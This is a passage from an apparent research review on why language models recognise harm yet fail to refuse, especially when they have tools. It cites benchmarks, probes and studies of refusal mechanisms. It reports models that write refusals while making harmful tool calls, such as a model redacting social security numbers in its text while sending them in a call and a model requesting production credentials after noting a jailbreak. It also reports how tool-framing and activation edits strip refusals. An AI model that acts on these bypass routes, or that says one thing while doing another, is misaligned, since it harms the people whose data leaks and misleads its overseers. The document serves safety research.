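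Because the benchmark scores the text only after all the tools have run, a refusal may come from a model that looked up a record, saw that it was sensitive, and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira consider this hard to reconcile with the many runs in which the model "made one forbidden call and stopped", but a model that changed its mind after one lookup would produce the same log. The mock tools make such cases more likely because they return all their data whatever the query, so a narrow question can bring back records the model had no reason to expect. Cartagena and Teixeira list the timing of the scoring among their limitations, but reply that in a real deployment the query itself would be the violation. That is true for confidential records but less clear for a tool that only reads public pages.

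Blocking also seems to inflate the count. The published rates imply about 1,000 GAP runs across the three system prompts. An analysis of the two modes without blocking, which make up two-thirds of all runs, found 511. About half of the GAP runs therefore came from the blocking mode, which makes up only a third of the data. One likely reason is that a model whose call fails may write that it cannot provide the records, which looks like a refusal. Another is that the model has no personal data to print, so a run that would otherwise be a LEAK can become a GAP. If the same proportion holds for the 219, the software had already stopped the call in about half of them.

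The method of detecting refusals is less of a worry. The benchmark searches the final message for set phrases, which has worked badly in other studies, but GPT-5.2 judged a subset of the messages here and agreed with the search 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the search missed a text that GPT-5.2 counted as safe, so it tends to undercount safe texts. Neither method distinguishes a model that objects to the request from one that reports a failed call.

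In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with a redaction mark in its message while sending the real values, such as social security numbers, in a tool call. Because the model hid the data and sent it out at the same time, these runs aren't cases of looking first and refusing later.

In another run, Claude identified a jailbreak in its written reasoning and resolved not to help anyone bypass security. It then requested four production credentials, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. A keyword classifier flagged 222 of 254 unsafe Claude runs for a similar pattern, in which the model acknowledged the risk and then acted. Nobody has validated that classifier against human labels, so the number is only a rough guide.

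### Refusals in the same turn as the call

*Before Retrieval Begins* examines the timing problem more directly in seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each given one tool that fetched a web page from an address in the request. Among the calls that followed harmful requests, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn, before the model had seen the page. The rate ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo. GPT-4o labelled the refusals and counted only objections to the harm itself, so messages about failed calls didn't qualify.

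The study scores the answer that follows a tool call, not the call itself, which only fetches a page. On average, 74.5% of the answers after a call were harmful. Mistral 7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time. A test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it as the safest of the seven models.

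This mismatch between text and tool calls also occurs with ordinary workplace requests that contain no jailbreak. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz et al., 2026) gave 30 models 108 unethical requests in five languages, such as filtering job applicants by sex. It considered only calls that could change something and had at least one meaningful detail filled in, which excludes a plain database look-up. In 8.57% of the cases with such a call, the model refused or objected in words while making a harmful call.

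That percentage isn't comparable with the conditional GAP rate, which is a share of the runs with safe text, not of the calls. It may also be too high. When one of the researchers checked 83 cases by hand, only two-thirds of those the judge model had placed in this category belonged there.

Bonás and colleagues also found that removing the ethical instructions from the system prompt raised the share of runs with harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%. For some models, the rate also varied greatly by language. With the ethical instructions in place, Llama 3.1 8B took a harmful action in 1.23% of English runs and 40.22% of Hindi ones.

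### Comparing chat with tool use

The GAP benchmark scores text and tool calls in the same run, so it can't show whether a model would have refused the request in an ordinary conversation. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether the model has a safeguard that it fails to apply when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected this evidence for five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote three versions of each request, one for chat without tools, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools under jailbreak-style pressure. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, they measured how often it made an unsafe call for the matching version with tools.

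Without the added pressure, that happened for 9.8% of the refused requests with Command R 7B, 13.2% with Gemma 3 27B, 22.9% with Llama 3.1 70B, 28.7% with Mistral 7B and 51.9% with Qwen3-14B. The rates don't follow model size.

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat is somewhat less likely to make unsafe tool calls for it. The published rates imply that Llama made unsafe calls for about 48% of the harmful requests it had not refused in chat, roughly twice its rate for those it had refused. Qwen's rates were much closer, at about 62% for requests it had not refused and 52% for those it had, so a chat test of Qwen would be a poor guide to its behaviour with tools.

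Command R's low figure needs the same caution as Claude's result above. The model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but it also did so for only 40% of harmless ones, so it seems to make few tool calls in general. Every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

The versions with tools name specific tools and the chat versions don't, so the wording changes along with the format. Two other studies help separate these factors. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models with tools. Refusal fell when tools were merely available and fell further when the prompt asked for a tool call. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and varied the tools and the prompt independently. Tools raised the rate of failed refusals by 3.8 points with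 a minimal prompt and by 4.2 points with a structured one.

Both results suggest that tool access itself has an effect. The second effect is small compared with the double-digit rates in other studies, so wording, jailbreak pressure and the choice of model may account for much of the rest.

### Differences between kinds of harm

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared harmful requests in 1,040 pairs covering 13 kinds of harm. One request in each pair states the aim directly, and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. Both prompts give the model the role of an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. A judge model classified the two requests as having the same intent in nearly all the pairs.

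| Model | Refusal, direct request | Refusal, tool operations | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% | 10.9 (from unrounded rates) |

The drop in refusals is significant for all three models by the McNemar test. But a model that doesn't refuse may only ask a question or make a harmless call. The GAP benchmark is better here because it checks the calls themselves.

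When requests were put in tool form, models complied with more than half of those involving fraud and discrimination but still refused most of those involving hate speech. The study attributes this difference to how easily a request breaks down into ordinary steps. A fraud can be split into a look-up, an edited record and a payment, all steps an honest employee might also take. Hate speech has to appear somewhere as text, even if only in a field of a tool call.

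*Before Retrieval Begins* offers some indirect support. Replacing the harmful operation in a request with a neutral verb raised the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, while replacing the harmful topic raised it by 8. If models rely mainly on the verb, a request that replaces "defraud" with a list of function names removes their best clue that the request is harmful. But the replacements also made the requests less harmful, so part of the 19-point increase was appropriate.

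Uneven safety training could also produce this pattern. Developers have worked on hate speech for years and may have given the model far fewer examples of workplace discrimination. In that case, the model might help with discrimination in chat too, and a compliance rate above 50% with tools would partly reflect a missing safeguard. The overall drop in refusals shows that format matters, but not how much the model already complied with each kind of request before the format changed.

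Differences between fields in the GAP benchmark don't settle the question. Under the neutral prompt, the average TC-safe rate was 56% in employment and 54% in law, but only 20% in education and 21% in infrastructure, although every field used the same seven types of scenario. Employment had the highest rate, whereas discrimination was among the weakest categories in the matched pairs. But the employment scenarios mostly concern access to confidential staff data, so the two results concern different harms.

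Law had the second-highest rate of safe calls under the neutral prompt but accounted for 108 of the 219 GAP runs under the safety-reinforced prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" reliably trigger a written refusal without stopping the call. If so, adding more refusals in legal language would improve the text score without changing the calls.

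## Why a model that recognises harm may still not refuse

To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognise the harm and then start a refusal, and either step can fail. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests in encoded text, points out that the two failures need different remedies. A model that no longer recognises the harm needs more or better safety data. More examples of harmful requests may do little, however, if the model already recognises the harm and answers anyway. In that case, the step that turns recognition into refusal needs repair.

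*Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, summarises a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found separate patterns of activations for harmfulness and refusal inside a model. The harmfulness pattern appeared at the user's instruction, and the refusal pattern at the tokens just after it. Under some jailbreaks that stopped the model from refusing, the harmfulness pattern remained.

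### Following a request through the model

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to score every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

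Each layer makes two additions. Its attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for the word "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Its MLP module (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. If $x_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ the attention module's addition and $m_\ell$ the MLP's addition, then

$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}} = x_\ell + a_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell^{\text{attn}} + m_\ell$$

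Weng and colleagues could measure what each module contributes because the modules only add to the stream. They paired each of 100 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt of similar sentence structure, so that length and style would explain less of any difference in the activations.

They measured recognition by training a linear probe on each module's addition for 70 of the pairs and testing it on 30 others. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

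Refusal needed a different measure. At any point in the stack, Weng and colleagues took the residual vector $h$ and converted it into vocabulary scores $z(h)$ as if the remaining layers did not exist. They then compared two groups of eight tokens. Group $\mathcal{R}$ holds tokens that often open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and group $\mathcal{C}$ holds tokens that often open a helpful answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The refusal evidence score is

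$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

RES is the natural logarithm of the total probability of the refusal openings divided by the total probability of the helpful openings. A module's refusal writing is the change in RES caused by the module's addition.

Suppose that before an MLP acts, the refusal openings have a combined probability of 10% and the helpful openings 80%, so RES is ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. After it acts, the refusal openings have 80% and the helpful ones 10%, so RES is 2.08 and the MLP has written 4.16 towards refusal. On the matching harmless prompt, the same MLP raises the refusal openings from 2% to 4% and leaves the helpful ones at 80%, which changes RES by 0.69. The harm-selective writing is the difference between the two changes, 3.47. Without the subtraction, an MLP that pushed every prompt towards refusal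 would be mistaken for a safeguard.

### What post-training adds

The comparison covered 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an instruct model, which had also been post-trained. In all 36 models, probes detected harm more easily from the attention modules than from the MLPs, and the gap was widest in the early layers. Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and post-training did not make it systematically easier to detect.

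Post-training increased what the models' components write towards refusal. The MLPs' total rose in all 18 pairs of base and post-trained models, while the attention modules' total rose in 12 and by much less. The MLPs also offset each other less. In the base models, some MLP layers cancelled 78% of what others wrote towards refusal, and post-training cut this to 32%.

To check that the MLPs weren't just writing more strongly in general, Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement with 16 control sets of tokens. The MLPs wrote 1.10 times as strongly towards the refusal words as towards the controls in the base models, and 4.20 times as strongly after post-training.

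The MLPs' positive writing also moved to later layers in the instruct models. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 63.86% of it, compared with 23.01% in the base models. An even spread would give 25%. An instruct model therefore has information about harm in its early layers, but most of the MLPs' contribution to refusal comes near the end.

The evidence that refusal writing shifts to late layers is weaker than the evidence that it gets stronger. In the main comparison, only the instruct models received a chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's). As a control, Weng and colleagues gave both models in six base and instruct pairs the same plain-text prompt. Refusal writing still increased from base to instruct in all six pairs, but the late layers' share of it increased in only two. In Llama 3.1 8B, that share fell slightly, from 25.41% to 22.60%.

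This control also suggests that the text around a request can halve Llama 3.1 8B's push towards refusal, which matters for output formats. The model's total refusal writing was 12.32 with the chat template and 6.17 with the plain-text prompt, for the same set of requests. This is only a hint, because the two numbers come from separate analyses of one model.

Correlations like these can't show that recognition contributes to refusal, so the researchers also intervened on the model. They took the attention outputs from a harmful prompt and inserted them into the run of the matching harmless prompt. Gemma 4 12B then refused 58 of 100 harmless prompts, up from 14. When the researchers also reset the outputs of some later MLPs to their original values, refusals fell to 16, which suggests that the inserted attention outputs had caused refusals largely through those MLPs.

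On new prompts, resetting the MLPs removed between 26.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 82.8% (Gemma 4 12B) of the change in RES. Resetting the attention modules in the same layers removed at most 19.2%. The pattern was weaker in other models. Qwen3.5 9B refused 29 harmless prompts both before and after the insertion. With reasoning switched on, the insertion hardly changed refusals in any of the three models tested. Resetting randomly chosen later MLPs also had some effect, so there seems to be no single refusal layer.

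*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied models that skip some layers to save computation. On one set of harmful prompts, an ordinary Llama model gave harmful answers 8.33% of the time, while two layer-skipping models did so 41.67% and 31.25% of the time. Harm was detectable in earlier layers, yet running or skipping one later layer could change whether the answer was safe. This fits the idea that recognition comes first and refusal depends on later computation. But running more layers sometimes made answers less safe, so not every later layer makes refusal more likely.

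### Refusal at the start of the visible answer

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its visible answer, so there are more points at which it can begin to refuse. Weng and colleagues measured six Qwen reasoning models at six positions. Harm was detectable at every position, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. The refusal signal written by the MLPs was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the first visible word.

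With reasoning switched off, the median at the same position was 13.94. On the scale of the invented example, that makes the ratio of refusal openings to helpful openings about a million times what it is for harmless prompts.

The measure probably produces part of the jump. It counts English words that open an answer, which are more likely to appear at the start of an answer than midway through a chain of thought. Three alternative word lists gave the same jump in two models, but two came from the first tokens of visible answers and the third was the single word "I". A model's reasoning could already be leading to a refusal midway through, and the score might not show it until the answer began.

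In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. They gave four open models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote up to five chains of thought per prompt and up to five answers per chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers from different chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

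To find where each model settled on complying or refusing, the researchers regenerated the rest of its reasoning after each sentence, using the 32 prompts per model on which reasoning made the most difference. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 attempts each. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about a safety policy, settled on an outcome more gradually.

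Because these prompts were chosen for their sensitivity, they provide little evidence about plainly harmful requests that a model always refuses. They do show that a model does not necessarily become committed to a refusal at the start of the visible answer, where the refusal appears.

### Why safety training concentrates on the first few tokens

The idea that the start of an answer carries most of the safety is older than these measurements. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, token by token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token $v$ the same probability and grows as their predictions differ:

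$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{trained}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

One study measured how far a safety-trained model's token predictions diverged from the base model's over ready-made harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

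In a second experiment, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For Gemma 7B it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models can already finish a refusal once it has been started, so safety training can get most of its effect by making those first words more likely.

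Safety-trained models are more likely to give harmful answers when the answer doesn't open with a refusal. When Qi and colleagues gave such models the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening, because it hardly ever produces one.

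Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a deeper reason. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it, including those it has just written. Autoregressive consistency is its tendency to continue along whatever course the answer has taken. In their formal version, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is almost certain of every next token:

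$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The loss used in refusal training raises the score of each wanted token with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model little at positions where it already gives the wanted token a high probability. If a base model gives 2% to the first token of a refusal and 99% to a token near its end, training pushes the first token up with a strength of 0.98 and the later one with 0.01, so the model learns to start refusals but learns almost nothing at the later position.

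Lyu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the later positions stay close to the base model over a fixed number of small training steps. The proof covers both fine-tuning on refusals and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the claim. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but the proof needs values near 1. They describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language, where many continuations mean the same thing. At 0.5, training still pushes each later token with half the maximum strength, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. Autoregressive consistency explains why the early tokens get the strongest push, but probably not all of the imbalance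 that Qi and colleagues measured.

Lyu and colleagues found that even when a model starts by refusing, harmful text well after the start could still make the rest of the answer harmful. They conclude that training should teach a model to recover at any point in an answer, not just protect the first few words.

Both studies mainly used models without a reasoning stage. Training that grades whole answers, or teaches the model to reason about a policy before answering, may keep the model safe further into its answer. The gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B is compatible with this, but that model differs from the others in too many ways to attribute the pattern to its safety training alone.

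### Reasoning that notes a risk and then overrides it

When a reasoning model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, its written reasoning can sometimes show that recognition. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, through several open reasoning models. One judge model decided whether each final answer was harmful, and another decided whether the reasoning had identified a risk.

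Mao and colleagues found that in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had noted the risk and then reasoned its way to an answer. They call this pattern self-jailbreak and sort it into three types. The other unsafe cases looked like failures to notice the harm. For DeepSeek-R1, self-jailbreak accounted for 93.7% of unsafe cases.

| What the reasoning does after noting the risk | Share of self-jailbreak cases in five models |
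|---|---|
| Treats a warning or disclaimer as enough, and answers | 57.0–59.0% |
| Reinterprets the user's purpose as harmless, for example as study | 36.9–40.9% |
| Gets tangled in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt | 2.1–5.2% |

The shares are very similar across the five models, but two are DeepSeek models and three are Qwen3 models, so this is weaker evidence of a general pattern than five unrelated models would provide. The largest group resembles the tool runs in which a model wrote an objection but made the harmful call anyway, because in both cases the model writes cautious text and still helps.

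Reinterpreting the user's purpose is sometimes reasonable. Many questions about dangerous subjects have an innocent purpose, and a model that never considered one would refuse too much. The mistake in these cases was to assume an innocent purpose that the prompt didn't support.

A written remark about risk also gives different evidence from a probe. The judge checked for an explicit statement, which a model can write without much effect on what it does next. A model that writes nothing about risk may still represent the risk internally. The 80% figure also applies only to these jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues found that recognition was weakest for attacks that wrap a request inside another task, so a test set full of those attacks would probably include more cases where the model missed the harm.

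### Direct tests with tools

Two of the studies that compared chat with tool use also examined the models' internals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* measured refusal in eight open models as the set-up changed step by step from chat to tool use. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Refusal in chat | Tools visible, model told to reply in ordinary text | Model told to call a tool |
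|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model to act as an agent, without showing it any tools, made little consistent difference.

Probes could still detect harm when tools were present, and probes trained in one setting also worked in the other. In chat, a model refused requests with a fairly low reading on the harm measure, but with tools it refused only at a substantially higher reading. This is the clearest evidence so far that models have a safeguard they do not use in tool calls.

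The first column isn't strictly comparable with the other two. A judge model scored the chat answers, while in the tool settings the researchers checked whether the model had called the function that the harmful task needed. A model that gave harmful advice in text without making the call would presumably count as having refused.

The study also found that models represent harm with partly different neurons in chat and in tool use. In all seven models where this could be tested, disabling the neurons most important in one setting weakened the harm signal there more than disabling the neurons most important in the other. So tool use does more than weaken one shared mechanism, and a repair that works in chat may not work in tool use.

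In five open models, Gupta and colleagues used the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless chat prompts as a direction. They then measured how far each prompt's activations lay along it just before the model answered. With tools present, this value fell in four of the five models. In all five, a lower value predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86.

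If the fall in this value caused the unsafe calls, raising it again should prevent them. Restoring it to its level for the matching chat prompt prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and fewer than half for most models. In these cases, the model usually stopped calling tools and rarely made a safer call instead. Raising the value further prevented nearly all the unsafe calls but also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the output.

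The direction separates harmful from harmless requests, not refusals from compliance, so a fall in this signal could reflect weaker recognition of harm, a weaker tendency to refuse, or both. If the direction controlled refusal, removing it should lower the refusal rate, but in the Qwen and Gemma models removing it raised the rate in chat. The direction is therefore more useful for warning of a possible failure than for explaining it.

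In the same study, Gemma 3 27B made an unsafe call for 25% of the requests it had refused in chat when given a neutral system prompt, and for 3% when the prompt included safety reminders. A few sentences of reminders can't have taught the model what harm is, which also suggests that some of these models had a safeguard that the neutral prompt didn't activate. Reminders were not enough for every model, since Qwen3-14B's rate fell only from 63% to 39%.

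### When the format has no room for a refusal

These findings suggest why safety training can fail in structured output. The training mainly makes the model likely to start its visible answer with a refusal phrase. A JSON form starts with a bracket and a field name, and a tool call starts with a marker and a function name, so neither format would leave a natural place for that phrase. Once the model had filled in the first field, autoregressive consistency would lead it to fill in the rest.

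That last step, from the start of a chat answer to the start of a form, is an inference that none of these studies tested directly. It is consistent with the experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues in which telling the model to reply with only a letter made the first word of a refusal much less likely.

Other results show that having no place to write a refusal can't be the whole explanation. In the middle column of the table above, the prompt told the models to reply in ordinary text, so they could have opened with a refusal, but they still refused less than in chat. Some models in *Before Retrieval Begins* wrote a refusal and called the tool in the same turn. The Claude models in *PhantomFill* often wrote prose outside the JSON form, so a model can sometimes make room for a refusal when the software allows it.

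Having no place to put a refusal is therefore probably one of several causes. Adding a "decline" option to a form should help somewhat, but a model that now refuses only when the harm signal is stronger may not use it.

No published study appears to have measured whether a model recognises harm and writes a refusal while filling in a JSON form or picking from a fixed list. Studies of tool use come closest, because a tool definition is a schema, but a model with tools can usually still answer in text.

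Such a test would need new prompts and a list of refusal words that covers the ways of declining the particular form allows. The refusal evidence score, which is also one half of Weng and colleagues' diagnostic method Sentinel, is based on words like "Sorry". In a field that expects an amount of money, "Sorry" is improbable whether or not the request is harmful, and a model might decline by entering zero or leaving the field empty. A low score would then be weak evidence about whether the model was moving towards refusal.

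## Telling an unused safeguard from a missing one

Adding a "decline" option to a form could help a model that refuses the same request in conversation, but it would do little for a model that never refuses that request anywhere. A tester can tell these two failures apart, and detect lost recognition as well, with three checks run in order:

1. Make the request in its plainest form, in ordinary chat with no tools, schema or jailbreak, and measure how often the model responds safely.
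2. Put the same request into the failing format, along with harmless requests on the same themes, and measure how often the model refuses each kind.
3. If the model is safe in chat but not in the format, test whether a probe can still separate harmful from harmless requests there.

The plain request needs several wordings and repeated attempts. The tester should also switch off any external filter or log its refusals separately.

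A model can respond safely without refusing. Frank found an extreme example in political censorship. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 Chinese-language questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese government, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. A judge model gave the newer models' answers the maximum score for following the government's line, so a tester who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the censorship had gone. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, however.

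The harmless requests in the second check show whether refusal still depends on harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measures this with the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 82 points. When the researchers replaced letters with lookalikes from another alphabet and told the model the text was encoded, it refused 99% of both kinds of request. If they had tested only harmful requests, the rise from 92% to 99% would have looked like an improvement.

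The tester also has to confirm that the model understands the changed request, for example by asking the model to restate it. When requests were written in another encoding, Mistral 7B refused all of them, harmful or harmless, because it couldn't read them.

### Why the plain request comes first

A high probe score does not prove that a model has a safeguard, since Weng and colleagues found that harm is already readable in base models.

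Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt set used for training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on 2,474 other prompts. The probes therefore worked about as well after chat training as before it.

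Frank describes a model that seems to detect politically sensitive questions without acting on them. Probes of Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, could identify these questions, yet the model refused none of them in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. Frank infers from this behaviour, not from training records, that the developer never trained the model to act on what it detects. Frank also left Yi out of the main results because of data quality problems.

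Suppose a developer skips the plain request and probes a model on a kind of harm it was never trained to refuse. The probe scores well, so the developer concludes that the safeguard exists but isn't working in the form, and redesigns the form. The model keeps giving harmful answers because the safeguard was missing. The developer could have found this out in minutes by trying the plain request.

### Probes that succeed or fail for the wrong reason

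Simple algebra explains why Frank got 100% training accuracy even with shuffled labels. To match every label exactly, a probe has to solve one equation for each of the 48 prompts,

$$w^\top x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 48,$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt's activation vector and $y_i$ its label. The probe has 4,096 weights in $w$ with which to do so. Unless some of the activation vectors are weighted sums of others, a solution exists for every possible list of labels, even a random one.

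Frank ran the same kind of probe on unrelated pairs of topics. It separated food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, each with 100% accuracy at all 12 layers tested. These results don't show that Qwen3-8B has a special mechanism for food.

Testing on a held-out category gives better evidence. Frank trained the probe on five political topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising words about one event. At each model's best layer, average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100%. But each held-out topic had only two to eight test prompts, and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, accuracy was 94.8% at the best layer and 78.8% on average across the middle and later layers. A tester should choose the layer using only the training categories, as Tsatsos did.

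Comparing formats can also mislead, because the tester uses the same requests twice. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* withdrew a result for this reason. Its probe, trained on plain requests, separated harmful from harmless encoded versions of the same requests almost perfectly in all four models. But when a model can decode a request, the encoded version produces activations close to those of the plain one, so the probe could have succeeded by matching individual requests it had already seen.

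Once the researchers left the test requests out of training, the probe scores fell to between 0.618 and 0.811. A tester should keep every version of a request on the same side of the split between training and test data. Even the lower scores may be inflated, because the harmful requests were longer on average than the harmless ones. Length alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.654, higher than the lowest probe score.

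Vocabulary can mislead a probe in a similar way. Tsatsos compared each probe with a classifier that saw only the text of the prompt. On XSTest, a set in which harmless questions share alarming words with harmful ones (killing a computer process, for instance), the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, compared with 0.03 to 0.20 on other prompts. The probes were therefore picking up more than words. But they also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so part of what they detected was the appearance of harm.

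A probe can also miss harm that the model does represent internally. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on Gemma 3 4B was 98.8% accurate on data like its training set but caught only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test collection. A probe trained on different data caught 29.5% of them in the same model. Because the result depended so heavily on the probe's training data, neither figure is a good measure of what the model represents. AUC is a better measure than accuracy for this check because it doesn't depend on where the tester sets the cut-off between harmful and harmless.

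A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer and the model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate probe for each kind of harm and used the highest score. On HarmBench, this worked well in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and worse in the first and last layers. Accuracy was much lower in Qwen2 7B. A developer who probed only the last layer of Llama could get a poor result because of the layer and wrongly conclude that the model had lost its ability to recognize harm.

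A low score from a probe trained on chat prompts isn't enough to diagnose lost recognition. The tester should also train a new probe on different requests in the failing format. If the new probe succeeds, the model still encodes the information, but in a different way. Even if probes fail at every layer, a more complex classifier might find the information, so lost recognition is never quite certain.

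### Frank's four levels of evidence

Frank ranks claims about what a model encodes by the tests behind them.

| Level | Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probe separates the prompts used to train it | Very little, if each prompt has more activation values than there are prompts |
| 2 | The probe works on a category left out of training | The activations carry a general concept |
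| 3 | Changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the output | The model uses that information |
| 4 | Researchers examine how the changed outputs go wrong | What else that direction carries |

The third check needs at least level 2. Level 3 matters when the developer plans a repair that relies on a particular direction inside the model.

In Frank's account, a model detects a concept, routes it to a policy such as refusing or answering, and then generates the text. In these terms, lost recognition is a failure of detection. With an unused safeguard, the model detects the harm but routes it to refusal only in chat, not in the failing format. With a missing safeguard, the model has no trained route from that kind of harm to refusal, whether or not it detects the harm.

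Frank tested the routing stage by suppressing the direction that separated politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. This reportedly ended refusals in every model tested, while suppressing unrelated directions, such as formality, changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 points. Only Qwen3-8B then described the wrong event, which it did in 39% of its answers, for example writing about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. In that model, the direction seems to encode facts about the event as well as the decision to censor it.

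This evidence is weaker than Frank's summary suggests. In the comparison of the other models, people rated 17 of 32 answers accurate after the change, up from 15 of 32 before it. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention that ended refusals did more than cancel the direction; it pushed the activations several times as far the opposite way. The result also depended on the prompts used to find the direction. A direction taken from prompts about Tiananmen removed nearly all refusals on that topic, but one taken from eight topics lowered the refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18%.

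Political censorship is a convenient test because some models refuse factual questions that others answer, but it is only one policy. In four of five models, the political direction was almost perpendicular to the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests, so refusals of harmful requests may work differently. A small test on gender stereotypes found a direction, but suppressing it didn't change the output. Frank says the three-stage description fits the results, but other internal arrangements could produce the same results. The argument about training accuracy still applies to any topic, because it depends only on the number of prompts and the size of the activation vectors.

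Small samples gave misleading results twice in Frank's study. With eight prompts per condition, Baidu's ERNIE seemed to censor questions about China 50 points less often than matched questions about Western countries. With 32 prompts, it censored the China questions 74 points more often. Estimates of how directions relate to each other also changed with more prompts, and Frank recommends at least 60–90 pairs of prompts for these estimates.

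### Sentinel's perception and decision scores

Weng and colleagues turned their measurements of recognition and refusal into a diagnostic method called Sentinel. It gives each prompt two scores before the model starts to answer. The perception score $P$ measures how strongly the attention modules signal harm, and the decision score $D$ measures how strongly the MLPs push towards refusal:

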